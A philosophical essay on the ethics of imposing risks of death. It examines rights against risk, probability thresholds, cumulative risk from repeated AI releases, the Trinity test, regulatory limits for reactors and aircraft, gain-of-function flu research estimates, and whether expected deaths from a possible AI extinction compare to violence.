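Bill may have infringed one of Joe's rights without harming him, but only if Joe has a right against being put at risk that is separate from his right not to be harmed. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson explained why in *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986), a collection that includes her essay "Imposing Risks". In a passage that Maheshwari quotes, she says that if the gun does not fire, no one is harmed, so the right not to be harmed is not infringed. According to Bowen, Thomson later saw the appeal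 of a separate right against risk but denied that people have one.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks a risk can wrong people even when no one is hurt. He notes that Bill's act has the usual signs of a rights infringement: no amount of fun could justify it, and Joe or a bystander could use force to prevent it. Smith also thinks punishing Bill would be legitimate. Violence has the same signs, so a right against risk could make the norm against imposing risks on people nearly as firm as the norm against attacking them.

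It is hard to say which risks the right forbids. It can hardly forbid all of them, because anyone who makes toast creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills the neighbours. It might forbid only risks above some level, but Smith gives a counterexample. Suppose there are 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and only one of them is loaded, with a single bullet. Bill picks a revolver at random, points it at Joe and pulls the trigger once, which gives Joe a one in 600,000 chance of dying. If the limit were one in 500,000, Bill would infringe no right, but it would still be wrong for him to do this to Joe for fun.

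A limit on each person's risk also gives odd results for groups. Smith takes an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of being harmed. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance, and the chance that at least one of them is harmed is nearly two in three. If the limit is between those two individual risks, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not, though using the river is far more likely to hurt someone.

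Pathogen research can endanger millions of people while exposing each person to only a small risk. If a laboratory had a one in ten thousand chance of starting a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred, each person's risk of dying would be one in a million. Extinction is different because everyone dies. If an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance of dying from it, however many people there are. So an AI builder can't use a limit on individual risk to justify the project unless the chance of extinction is itself below that limit.

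McCarthy's own solution is that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can outweigh rights. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's medicine to save his own life. Smith replies that this makes rights too weak, since a right that can be outweighed by a wish for toast is not worth much. McCarthy also tries to distinguish making toast from roulette by intention, since Bill means to put Joe at risk and the person making toast does not. But suppose Bill's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on Joe. Smith says this is hardly any better, even though Bill only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone.

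Smith's solution is to measure risk by how much explanation the harm would need. If Bill's game killed Joe, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, the gas and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith ranks possible situations from most to least normal. The further down the ranking the first case of harm appears, the lower the act's "normic" risk. He proposes that people have a right against high normic risk. Bill's game infringes this right however many revolvers he uses, while making toast does not. This also solves the puzzle about groups, because if it would be normal for someone in the group to be harmed, it must be normal for some particular member to be harmed.

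The proposal explains the revolver cases well, but it seems too generous to careful builders. Smith considers a river behind a high fence, where trespassing is illegal. If someone downstream were hurt, people would ask how that person got past the fence, so dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights. That could be true even if so many people lived nearby that someone would still probably be hurt. A laboratory has seals, alarms and protective suits, and an escape would need several of them to fail. The normic risk of an escape is therefore low, whether the virus would cause a mild cold or kill a billion people. It is hard to believe that the size of the disaster makes no difference to what people may demand of the laboratory.

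Whether building AI wrongs people when no one is hurt depends on whether a takeover would be surprising. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence might say that a disaster would need no more explanation than the gun firing in Russian roulette. A sceptic like Yann LeCun would presumably think it needed much more. So they could agree on the probability of a takeover and still disagree about whether the builder infringes anyone's rights.

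A right against risk fits the other features of the builder's case. A person's right can be infringed without their ever learning of it, and Joe has his right even while he is asleep. It also makes little difference that the builder is in danger too. If Bill built a device that might shoot both of them, he could perhaps waive his own right, but he could not waive Joe's. The right supports a firm norm, but only up to a point. Smith does not claim that rights are absolute, and a cure for cancer is a much better reason for imposing a risk than fun. This roughly matches premise 1, on which ordinary benefits do not override the norm.

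### Risking death and killing

Maheshwari thinks many of these accounts overlook the obvious explanation. If you ask people why Bill should not have pulled the trigger, they will probably say that he could have killed Joe, and not mention Joe's range of options. She uses "Isolationism" for views that explain the wrong of risking by something other than the wrong of the act risked, and "Unificationism" for the view that the two wrongs are connected. In favour of Unificationism, she points out that at the same odds it is worse to risk a worse act. Risking someone's death is worse than risking a bruise, as one would expect if the wrong of risking came from the wrong of the act.

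Parr and Slavny hold a version of this view. They argue that risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. For example, killing Joe would be wrong partly because he would lose his life, and Bill makes that loss more probable. Maheshwari objects that risking a killing does not raise the probability of everything that would make the killing wrong. If a killing is wrong partly because of the killer's intention, pulling the trigger does not make that intention more probable, since Bill either already has it or does not. She also worries that risking a killing just means making it more probable, in which case the explanation would be that risking is wrong because it is risking.

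Maheshwari's alternative, the "Simple Account", is that when it is wrong to risk doing something, this is because doing it is wrong in general. She can agree with Thomson that Bill did not harm Joe and that harm to Joe therefore cannot explain the wrong, because her explanation is the general fact that killing is wrong, which is true whether or not Bill kills anyone. She compares Bill with a person who tries to do something wrong and fails, although she accepts that trying requires an intention and risking does not.

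The account also applies if Bill does not know that his gun is a fake. Joe loses no safe options and faces no objective risk, but Bill still acts wrongly because, for all he knows, he may be about to kill someone. The same goes for the Trinity test, which was a gamble with everyone's life only on the evidence available at the time.

Maheshwari's account connects risking death to killing more directly than the other accounts here. Oberdiek groups what Bill does to Joe with laying traps, and Finkelstein groups it with going against people's wishes. Maheshwari holds that it is wrong because killing is wrong, which is the kind of reason the second half of premise 2 needs. The account also applies easily to billions of people. Killing a baby is wrong whatever the baby prefers, and killing people is no less wrong when they don't see it coming. A builder who would die too still risks killing everyone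 else. The account is less able to explain how the risk wrongs people who would never be born if humanity died out, because preventing someone's birth is not killing them.

But killing is not always violence. Bill risks shooting a man in the head, whereas the taxi driver risks killing his passengers in an accident, and most builders are more like the taxi driver. On Maheshwari's account, then, what they do takes its wrongness from that of killing people by accident after knowingly endangering them. This may well be graver than most acts of violence when the accident could kill eight billion people. So the account lends some support to the claim that building can be as bad as violence, but much less to the claim that it is violence.

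The account also leaves open how much of the gravity of killing carries over to the risk of killing. Someone could accept it and think that a 1% risk of killing Joe is a hundredth as bad as killing him, or half as bad. Maheshwari claims only that wrongful risking is pro tanto wrong, and she begins from cases where the risk is already clearly wrong. She does not think all risks are wrong. It would be wrong to give a starving person food that was sure to poison them, but it is fine to give them food with a slight chance of doing so. Poisoning is equally wrong in both cases, so the difference has to come from the probability and the good that the food will do.

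## How likely the harm must be

Nearly everything people do has some chance of killing someone, so if the norm against killing forbade every act with such a chance, it would forbid driving and cooking. It would allow Russian roulette if it forbade only acts that are nearly certain to kill, because five of the six chambers are empty. Premise 2 covers only a "serious" chance of death, so its defenders have to explain how large a chance counts as serious.

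The difficulty is greatest for people who think some constraints are absolute. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three positions they could take. One is that any chance of breaking the constraint rules an act out. But any act might break a promise the person has forgotten making, so someone who treats promises as absolute would have to conclude that every act is wrong. Another is that the constraint applies only to acts that are certain to break it, but then it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Acts above the threshold are forbidden whatever their benefits, but good enough consequences can justify acts below it.

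An absolutist could avoid choosing a probability threshold by forbidding only intentional killing, though Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. This rule would also excuse nearly everyone who builds a dangerous technology, just as it would excuse the taxi driver.

### Compensation and fair practices

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends very strong individual rights, Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He thought the natural-rights tradition had no principled way to draw the line. Drawing it at some minimum amount of expected harm would not work, because stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. He also did not want to ban every risky act, since a society that did so would hardly be free. Instead, he gave compensation a large role. People may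 do many risky things if they pay for the damage, and a society that bans a risky activity may owe something to people the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may not drive.

Compensation works reasonably well for car accidents, but no laboratory could pay for the harm of a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

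The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson judges a risk by the practice it belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes his principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another but all get to travel, and even people who never drive depend on ambulances and deliveries. Russian roulette fails it however many chambers the revolver has, because Joe gains nothing from a practice of firing at people in their sleep. Hansson can therefore allow people to make toast but forbid the game with 100,000 revolvers, even though it gave Joe only a one in 600,000 chance of dying.

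Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also starts from whole classes of acts, asking what would happen if everyone were permitted to impose a certain kind of risk, or if no one were. A general permission to impose some risks would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed, while prohibiting everyone from imposing others, presumably including the risks of making toast, would restrict people's freedom too much.

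It is less clear whether builders take part in a fair practice. Vaccines from virus research may reach many of the people the research endangers. AI companies can make a similar argument about the cures they hope for, but these are mostly forecasts. A farmer who never uses a chatbot also faces the same risk of extinction as the companies' shareholders. Applying Hansson's principle also requires thinking about probability. Suppose a new power source would give everyone free electricity but had a 5% chance of killing everyone. For any person exposed to this risk, nobody can tell whether the power source "works to her advantage" without deciding whether free electricity is worth a 5% chance of death.

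The encyclopedia describes a related difficulty for anyone who tests rules by asking what everyone could reasonably accept. People often accept a tiny extra risk of death to save half an hour, for example by cycling to a shop instead of walking. That suggests they could accept a rule letting everyone impose tiny risks on others for small benefits. But if millions of people follow the rule, a few of them will almost certainly die as a result, and the rule is hard to justify to those few. Extinction would not sacrifice an unlucky few for everyone else's convenience, and this difference slightly favours the builder.

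### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is appealingly simple, but it is hard to say how to set one. One question in the encyclopedia is why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%. According to *Risk Ethics*, another encyclopedia entry, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and setting one without considering the benefits is implausible.

Arbitrariness alone does not seem like enough reason to reject a threshold. A speed limit of 50 is no more principled than one of 48, and towns are still right to have one. But a town can announce its limit and enforce it against everyone, whereas builders must each judge their own case under a moral threshold.

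In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle of rational choice. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He believes that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and that breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to meet any standard he might set for the outcome, and more likely to meet some. Painting then "stochastically dominates" the game, and Tarsney thinks it is always irrational to choose a dominated option. If the chance that he promised is only 49%, going to the game has a 51% chance of turning out at least as well as an enjoyable game with no promise broken, while painting has a 49% chance. Painting no longer dominates, so the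 principle doesn't rule out going to the game.

The result is a threshold of one half, at least in simple cases. Few other proposals give a reason for a particular number, as this one does, but one half is far too high for killing. A norm with that threshold would be almost worthless, because it would protect people only from builders who were more likely than not to kill them. Tarsney himself says that a judge should surely worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats one half as an outer limit, leaves room for stricter principles, and argues elsewhere that the threshold falls when people are more uncertain about how good their options are.

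Another approach lets the acceptable risk vary with the benefit. The encyclopedia gives an example in which killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, while saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many are saved. Killing someone for certain is then always wrong, but a risk of up to 10% of killing someone may be acceptable if it saves enough people. Lesser benefits justify smaller risks, so if a slice of toast is worth 0.001 on this scale, it justifies at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing a neighbour.

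This seems close to how sensible people think about driving and cooking, and it avoids both zero tolerance and an arbitrary cut-off. But the broken toaster in Smith's discussion of the right against risk is a problem for it. If a slice of toast justifies a one in a million chance of a fatal fire, it ought to justify the same chance of shooting Joe, and most people will not accept that. The numbers are also invented, so someone who wants to release an AI model can make almost any risk acceptable by choosing a high value for cured diseases.

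### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (a different Smith) made the best-known objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A rifleman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes that he should kill a skier who is trying to murder people and must never kill one who is unaware of the danger, but he can't be sure which kind each skier is.

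Suppose the rifleman may shoot only if he is at least 95% sure that he will not kill an innocent person. He is exactly 95% sure that each of the two skiers is a murderer, and the guilt of one is independent of the guilt of the other. The rule permits him to shoot either skier. But the chance that both are murderers is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the rule forbids him to shoot both, because he would have nearly a 10% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

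Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is fine whether or not you do the other, it should be fine to do both. The same problem arises in criminal courts. If a court convicts a thousand people and is 95% sure of each one's guilt, about fifty will be innocent. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent may accept each verdict on its own but still have to condemn the court for the thousand convictions taken together.

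The natural reply is to judge each shot separately. The rule would then let the rifleman kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, even if he were skilled enough to do it, because that single act would have nearly a 10% chance of killing an innocent person.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the threshold should apply to each person whose rights are at stake. Each skier can complain only about the 5% chance that he himself is innocent, so it makes no difference how many bullets the rifleman uses. This seems right about the skiers, who are separate people with separate claims to their lives.

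The encyclopedia reports two objections. First, as in the earlier toxic chemical example, the rule allows many risks just below the threshold but forbids one risk just above it. Second, the original problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. If the limit is 0.1%, a factory could expose its one neighbour to a 0.09% chance of death every week. Each exposure would be within the limit, but the neighbour would have a 4.6% chance of dying within a year.

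Tarsney instead holds that whether an act is permissible depends only on the choice it belongs to, and that a series of acts is permissible if each of them is. He treats the shot that hits both skiers as two choices carried out with one movement, since the rifleman could have spared either man. But if the rifleman can only shoot both or neither, the shot is one choice and is impermissible under the threshold. So he may kill both skiers only if he could also have killed them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

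### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a threshold for AI in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

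Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. He thought that an AI clever enough to be terrifying could also prove theorems that people cannot, and perhaps explain consciousness or what came before the Big Bang. He also worried that stopping could do harm. He blames the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were saving the world, for making it rely more on fossil fuels, which then changed the climate. And he was already pessimistic about war, climate change and the survival of democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help.

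The last reason may be the strongest, because it compares the risk of building AI with the risk of not building it. If humanity has a high chance of destroying itself anyway, a technology that adds 2 percentage points to that risk but removes 5 makes people safer. Curiosity is a questionable reason to endanger people who don't share it. The nuclear example shows that refusing a technology can do harm, but the disasters people feared from reactors were far smaller than extinction.

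Many readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said so, though he did in fact put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later joked that he got this estimate by taking the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of 50%, which his friends who worry about AI would call sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends would. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommended the book of that title and conceded that its authors had seen further ahead than he had.

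The two figures measure quite different things. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% who comes to believe that the real danger is 10% should want to stop, and would not need to change their values to do so. Häggström is roughly in this position. He declines to name his own Faust parameter, but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He also puts it far above 10<sup>-30</sup>, since he thinks that crossing a street has a greater chance than that of starting a global catastrophe. (A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.)

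### Repeated releases

Häggström's main warning about the Faust parameter is that the risks add up. If 2% is an acceptable risk for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new model from OpenAI's competitors. He says that after a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

If the risks are independent, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving the first release, a 0.98 × 0.98 chance of surviving the first two, and so on. The chance of surviving 34 releases is 50.3%, and the chance of surviving 35 is 49.3%. The table compares this with a risk of 0.1% per release.

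| Releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

Real releases are probably not independent. Much of the doubt about each model comes from the same questions, such as whether current training methods can produce an AI that wants to take over. If the whole 2% came from one such question, and the answer were the same for every model, then surviving the first release would show that later ones were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed. But later models are more capable, so a safe GPT-5 is only weak evidence that GPT-8 will be safe, and the risk per release could easily rise. The figure of 35 releases is therefore an illustration, not a forecast, but Häggström is still right that limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk.

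Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could assess the two skiers' risks separately because those risks fell on different people. But every risky AI release endangers the same eight billion people, as the factory endangers the same neighbour every week. A limit that protects each person would therefore have to cover all the releases together, which also weakens the builders' case. Such a limit would not bring back the paralysis problem. A careful driver makes thousands of trips in a lifetime, but any one pedestrian faces only a tiny part of the total danger, so a lifetime of driving can stay within a limit that 35 risky releases would exceed.

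Tarsney's view would permit each release because it judges them one at a time. He supports it by noting that a deontologist refuses to tell a lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. That is a good reason not to commit a wrong now to reduce later wrongs, but a much weaker reason to ignore past risks when deciding whether to take another, especially since the builder can avoid the extra risk by not releasing the model.

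Aaronson's wording also fits a limit on the total risk from all releases better than a limit on each release. He would accept a 2% risk in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and no single chatbot provides those. A company that released one model with a 2% risk would use up the whole limit for a small part of that benefit.

It is harder to say who must keep to the total. If seven companies each made five releases with a 2% risk, each company would have imposed a risk of just under 10%, but together they would have left humanity with less than an even chance of avoiding disaster. A company could keep to a strict limit of its own and still contribute to that disaster. Unless someone counts all the companies' releases together, nobody can tell when the next one is too many.

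### The Trinity test

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

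Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller argument in the report dated 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, so the reaction should die out instead of spreading. As Häggström notes, they still wanted more work on the subject because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

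Writers on catastrophic risk often say that Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had come out above three in a million. The evidence for this is thin. The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, well over a decade after the test. Compton's 1956 memoir describes the fear that the bomb could ignite the air or the sea, and his demand for a firm assurance that it could not, but doesn't give that figure. Bethe insisted in the 1970s that ignition had never been a real possibility.

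The calculation also compares energy gained with energy lost, so it would not normally produce a probability such as three in a million. If the physics was right, the chance of ignition was zero, and the only remaining danger was that the physicists had made a mistake. Three in a million is a very small chance of error for a new calculation in a new field. In 1954 American weapon designers wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert, and their Castle Bravo bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected. So even if Compton did set the limit, nobody could have known that the project met it.

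If the story is true, Compton's limit was more than six thousand times stricter than Aaronson's 2%, and it applied during a war in which he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Aaronson was giving his personal feelings on a blog, not deciding whether to go ahead with a real test. Still, a useful check for people who find 2% reasonable for AI is whether they would have accepted it for Trinity.

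### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators have had to choose thresholds for acceptable risk before philosophers had derived any. In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living nearby already faces. The goal covers deaths soon after a reactor accident and amounts to a risk of roughly one in two million a year. A 2% chance of extinction would expose the same person to a risk 40,000 times as large.

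The Commission tied its number to dangers that people already live with, which partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. The choice of 0.1% over 0.2% is still arbitrary, but either would keep reactors a small part of the risk anyone faces. The same method applied to AI would give a limit far below any figure in the current debate.

Aviation regulators have taken into account that small risks add up. In Europe and the United States, designers of large aircraft must show that any failure likely to destroy the plane is "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at around one in a billion per hour of flight. According to the European guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed one accident in ten million hours from all system faults together. They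 then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives about one in a billion for each.

This is a sensible solution to the skiers' problem. The regulators set an acceptable total risk and divided it among the parts, instead of approving each part separately and hoping the total would be acceptable. Someone who accepted a 2% total risk of extinction from AI and expected 35 releases could likewise allow each release a risk of about one in 1,700.

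But the aviation figure is based on decades of crashes, which showed how often planes fail and why. No such record can exist for extinction, and without one it is hard to see how a company could show that a new model's risk is one in 1,700 and not one in 17. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it, and he thinks none of them has come close to doing so.

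## Counting expected deaths

About eight billion people are alive today. A technology with a one in a million chance of killing all of them has an expected death toll of 8,000, although it will almost certainly kill nobody. Somewhat larger probabilities give expected death tolls comparable to those of wars and genocides.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 |
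| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 2% (Aaronson's Faust parameter) | 160 million |
| 10% | 800 million |

The Second World War killed about 70 to 85 million people, so a 1% chance of extinction is comparable, in expected deaths, to the deadliest war in history. Even a three-in-a-million chance, the limit that Arthur Compton may have set for the Trinity test, would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

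Counting expected deaths is the most direct way to compare such risks with violence. If GPT-5 had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A company that knowingly killed 8,000 people to launch a chatbot would have committed a massacre. If expected deaths count in the same way as actual deaths, a company that takes the risk has done something just as bad.

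### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Häggström considers a version of the calculation that includes them, using philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. A one in a million chance of extinction then has an expected toll of 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. Bostrom's far larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or run human minds on computers. Under some of these, even a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of extinction has an expected toll in the trillions. Häggström points out that anyone who took such numbers literally could hardly cross a street.

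He doesn't base his argument on either version, because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He would give the 8,000 figure "very serious weight", but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, or say how large a benefit would justify it. He leaves out future generations because critics dispute whether hypothetical people should be counted, and he sees no need to win that argument when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

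Leaving out people who would never exist also seems right for the comparison with violence. They do not die, so "deaths" is the wrong word for most of the 10 billion. Someone can think that the loss of humanity's future would be the worst thing about extinction without seeing any resemblance between that loss and an attack.

### Flu experiments on ferrets

Scientists have made a much more detailed calculation of this kind for pathogen research. H5N1, a type of bird flu, seldom infects people, but it has killed close to 60% of those known to have caught it. Around 2011, teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5 viruses so that they could pass between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations might let bird flu start a human pandemic. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments like these. *Moratorium on Research Intended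 To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with an estimate of the expected deaths.

American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens recorded 4 accidental infections of staff in high-containment rooms over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models of how flu spreads, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year.

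Past flu pandemics infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, which in a world of 7 billion means between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (They print 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the 2 million appears to be an error, since it fits neither their inputs nor their final estimate.) Their final estimate is between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year one laboratory does this work. Using records from another group of laboratories, which count hours worked, they estimated between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

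Lipsitch and Inglesby call the calculation illustrative and expect others to correct it. They accept that the estimate may be too high, because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It may also be too low, because some countries have looser safety standards than the United States.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident records but reached a very different result. He calculated that at his own laboratory in Rotterdam, where ten people had access to the virus, an infected worker would infect someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such infection led to a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll from his laboratory would be only about 0.04 deaths a year, the same as for one jump in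 Häggström's taxi. Fouchier also thinks a pandemic toll that large is unrealistic.

He reached his estimate by multiplying a series of reduction factors. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) dispute nearly all of them in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's reason | Reduction in risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 4 infections involved a virus | About 14 times, partly from counting people instead of laboratories | Zero cases in so short a record proves little |
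| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | The accident records already include many vaccinated staff |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs may not work on an altered virus |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 times | Nearer 5 to 8 times, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 times | No data support the number, and someone must again notice |
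| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 times | The experiments were supposed to show what might spread in people |

Together, these reductions make the chance about 40 million times smaller. Three of them, the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, depend heavily on Fouchier's assumptions. Without those three, his estimate of 33 billion years would fall to 330,000 years.

The reply about viruses is especially strong. Under a standard statistical rule, an accident that has not happened in 2,044 laboratory-years could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is nearly the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. They also describe three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, in which staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Sealed cabinets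 in one laboratory don't protect people in another who receive such material without knowing it is dangerous.

Fouchier's claim about ferrets, if true, would remove much of the experiments' benefit as well as lowering their risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that if three in four of the altered viruses were mild in humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, which they still consider very high. But health officials who used the experiments to identify dangerous wild viruses would then be pursuing a fairly harmless one at least three times in four.

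Fouchier is right that an ordinary high-containment laboratory is a poor guide to his own, and his critics agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. An estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific suggests that this credit should be modest. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of such research in the United States causing an accidental pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. That range covers all the American laboratories combined, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply, but still millions of times higher than Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam.

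### The American ban

The U.S. government has since moved from pausing this research to banning federal funding for it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved in July, applies to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, an outcome such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist vaccines, when the result could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such experiments, reads the ban as covering those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

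An independent board must review proposals that might fall under the definition. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government thinks extending it would take further legislation. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding stays in force in the meantime. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. Phrases like "substantial risk" leave room for the same disagreement that Fouchier had with his critics.

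### An expectation is not a death toll

A technology with a 1% chance of causing extinction has an expected death toll of 80 million, averaged across the possible outcomes. The actual toll would be either eight billion or, far more likely, zero. A tyrant who kills 80 million people leaves that many victims and many more people in mourning, whereas someone who builds the technology without causing extinction leaves none.

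People have to choose before they know how things will turn out. Suppose an official can either save 80 villagers from a flood or remove a 1% chance that all 8,000 people in a town will die. She would be foolish to ignore the town just because its residents will probably be fine. Expected deaths give her a reasonable way to compare the two options, and each prevents 80. By the same reasoning, preventing a 1% chance of extinction could deserve as much effort as preventing a war.

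But how much effort a danger deserves is a separate question from how wrong it is to cause it. A road engineer who chooses a cheaper crash barrier, knowing that it will lead to about one extra death over its lifetime, causes as many expected deaths as a man who murders his neighbour, yet hardly anyone would consider the two equally bad. Counting expected deaths leaves out the fact that the engineer serves everyone who uses the road, perhaps including the person who dies, and has nothing against any of them.

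Counting expected deaths can also make an act look better than it is. Bill took a one in six chance of killing Joe, which is a sixth of an expected death. Most people would surely think he behaved more than a sixth as badly as a murderer, and some would see little difference between them. So an act that causes 80 million expected deaths could be worse or less bad than killing 80 million people. Expected deaths measure what is at stake, but how wrong the act is also depends on why the builder took the risk and how the builder treated the people exposed to it.

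### One gamble or eight billion

Suppose a company adds a chemical to the world's drinking water that gives each person an independent 1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, the same as for a 1% chance of extinction. But because the eight billion risks are independent, the company can be nearly certain that the toll will be within 30,000 of that number. Anyone would call this a massacre, because the company knows that it will kill an enormous number of people, even though it can't name any of them.

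An AI builder who takes a single 1% gamble with everyone's life has a 99% chance of killing no one. People who think that knowingly killing is much worse than risking a death would therefore judge the builder's act less serious than the company's. Two very different acts can both have 80 million expected deaths, even though only one of them obviously resembles mass killing.

However, it doesn't show that the single gamble is better. After the poisoning, about 7.9 billion survivors could stop the company, punish it and make sure that nobody did it again. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed 99% of people would be closer in badness to peace than to a war that killed everyone. If he is right, eight billion deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as 80 million, and the expected deaths understate the danger. But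 Parfit's main reason was the loss of future generations, so someone who sets them aside, as Häggström does, can't rely on that reason.

Using averages here also raises a technical problem. An insurer can set prices by expected value because it covers thousands of houses, so its losses come close to the average over time. Humanity's losses can't average out this way because it can go extinct only once.

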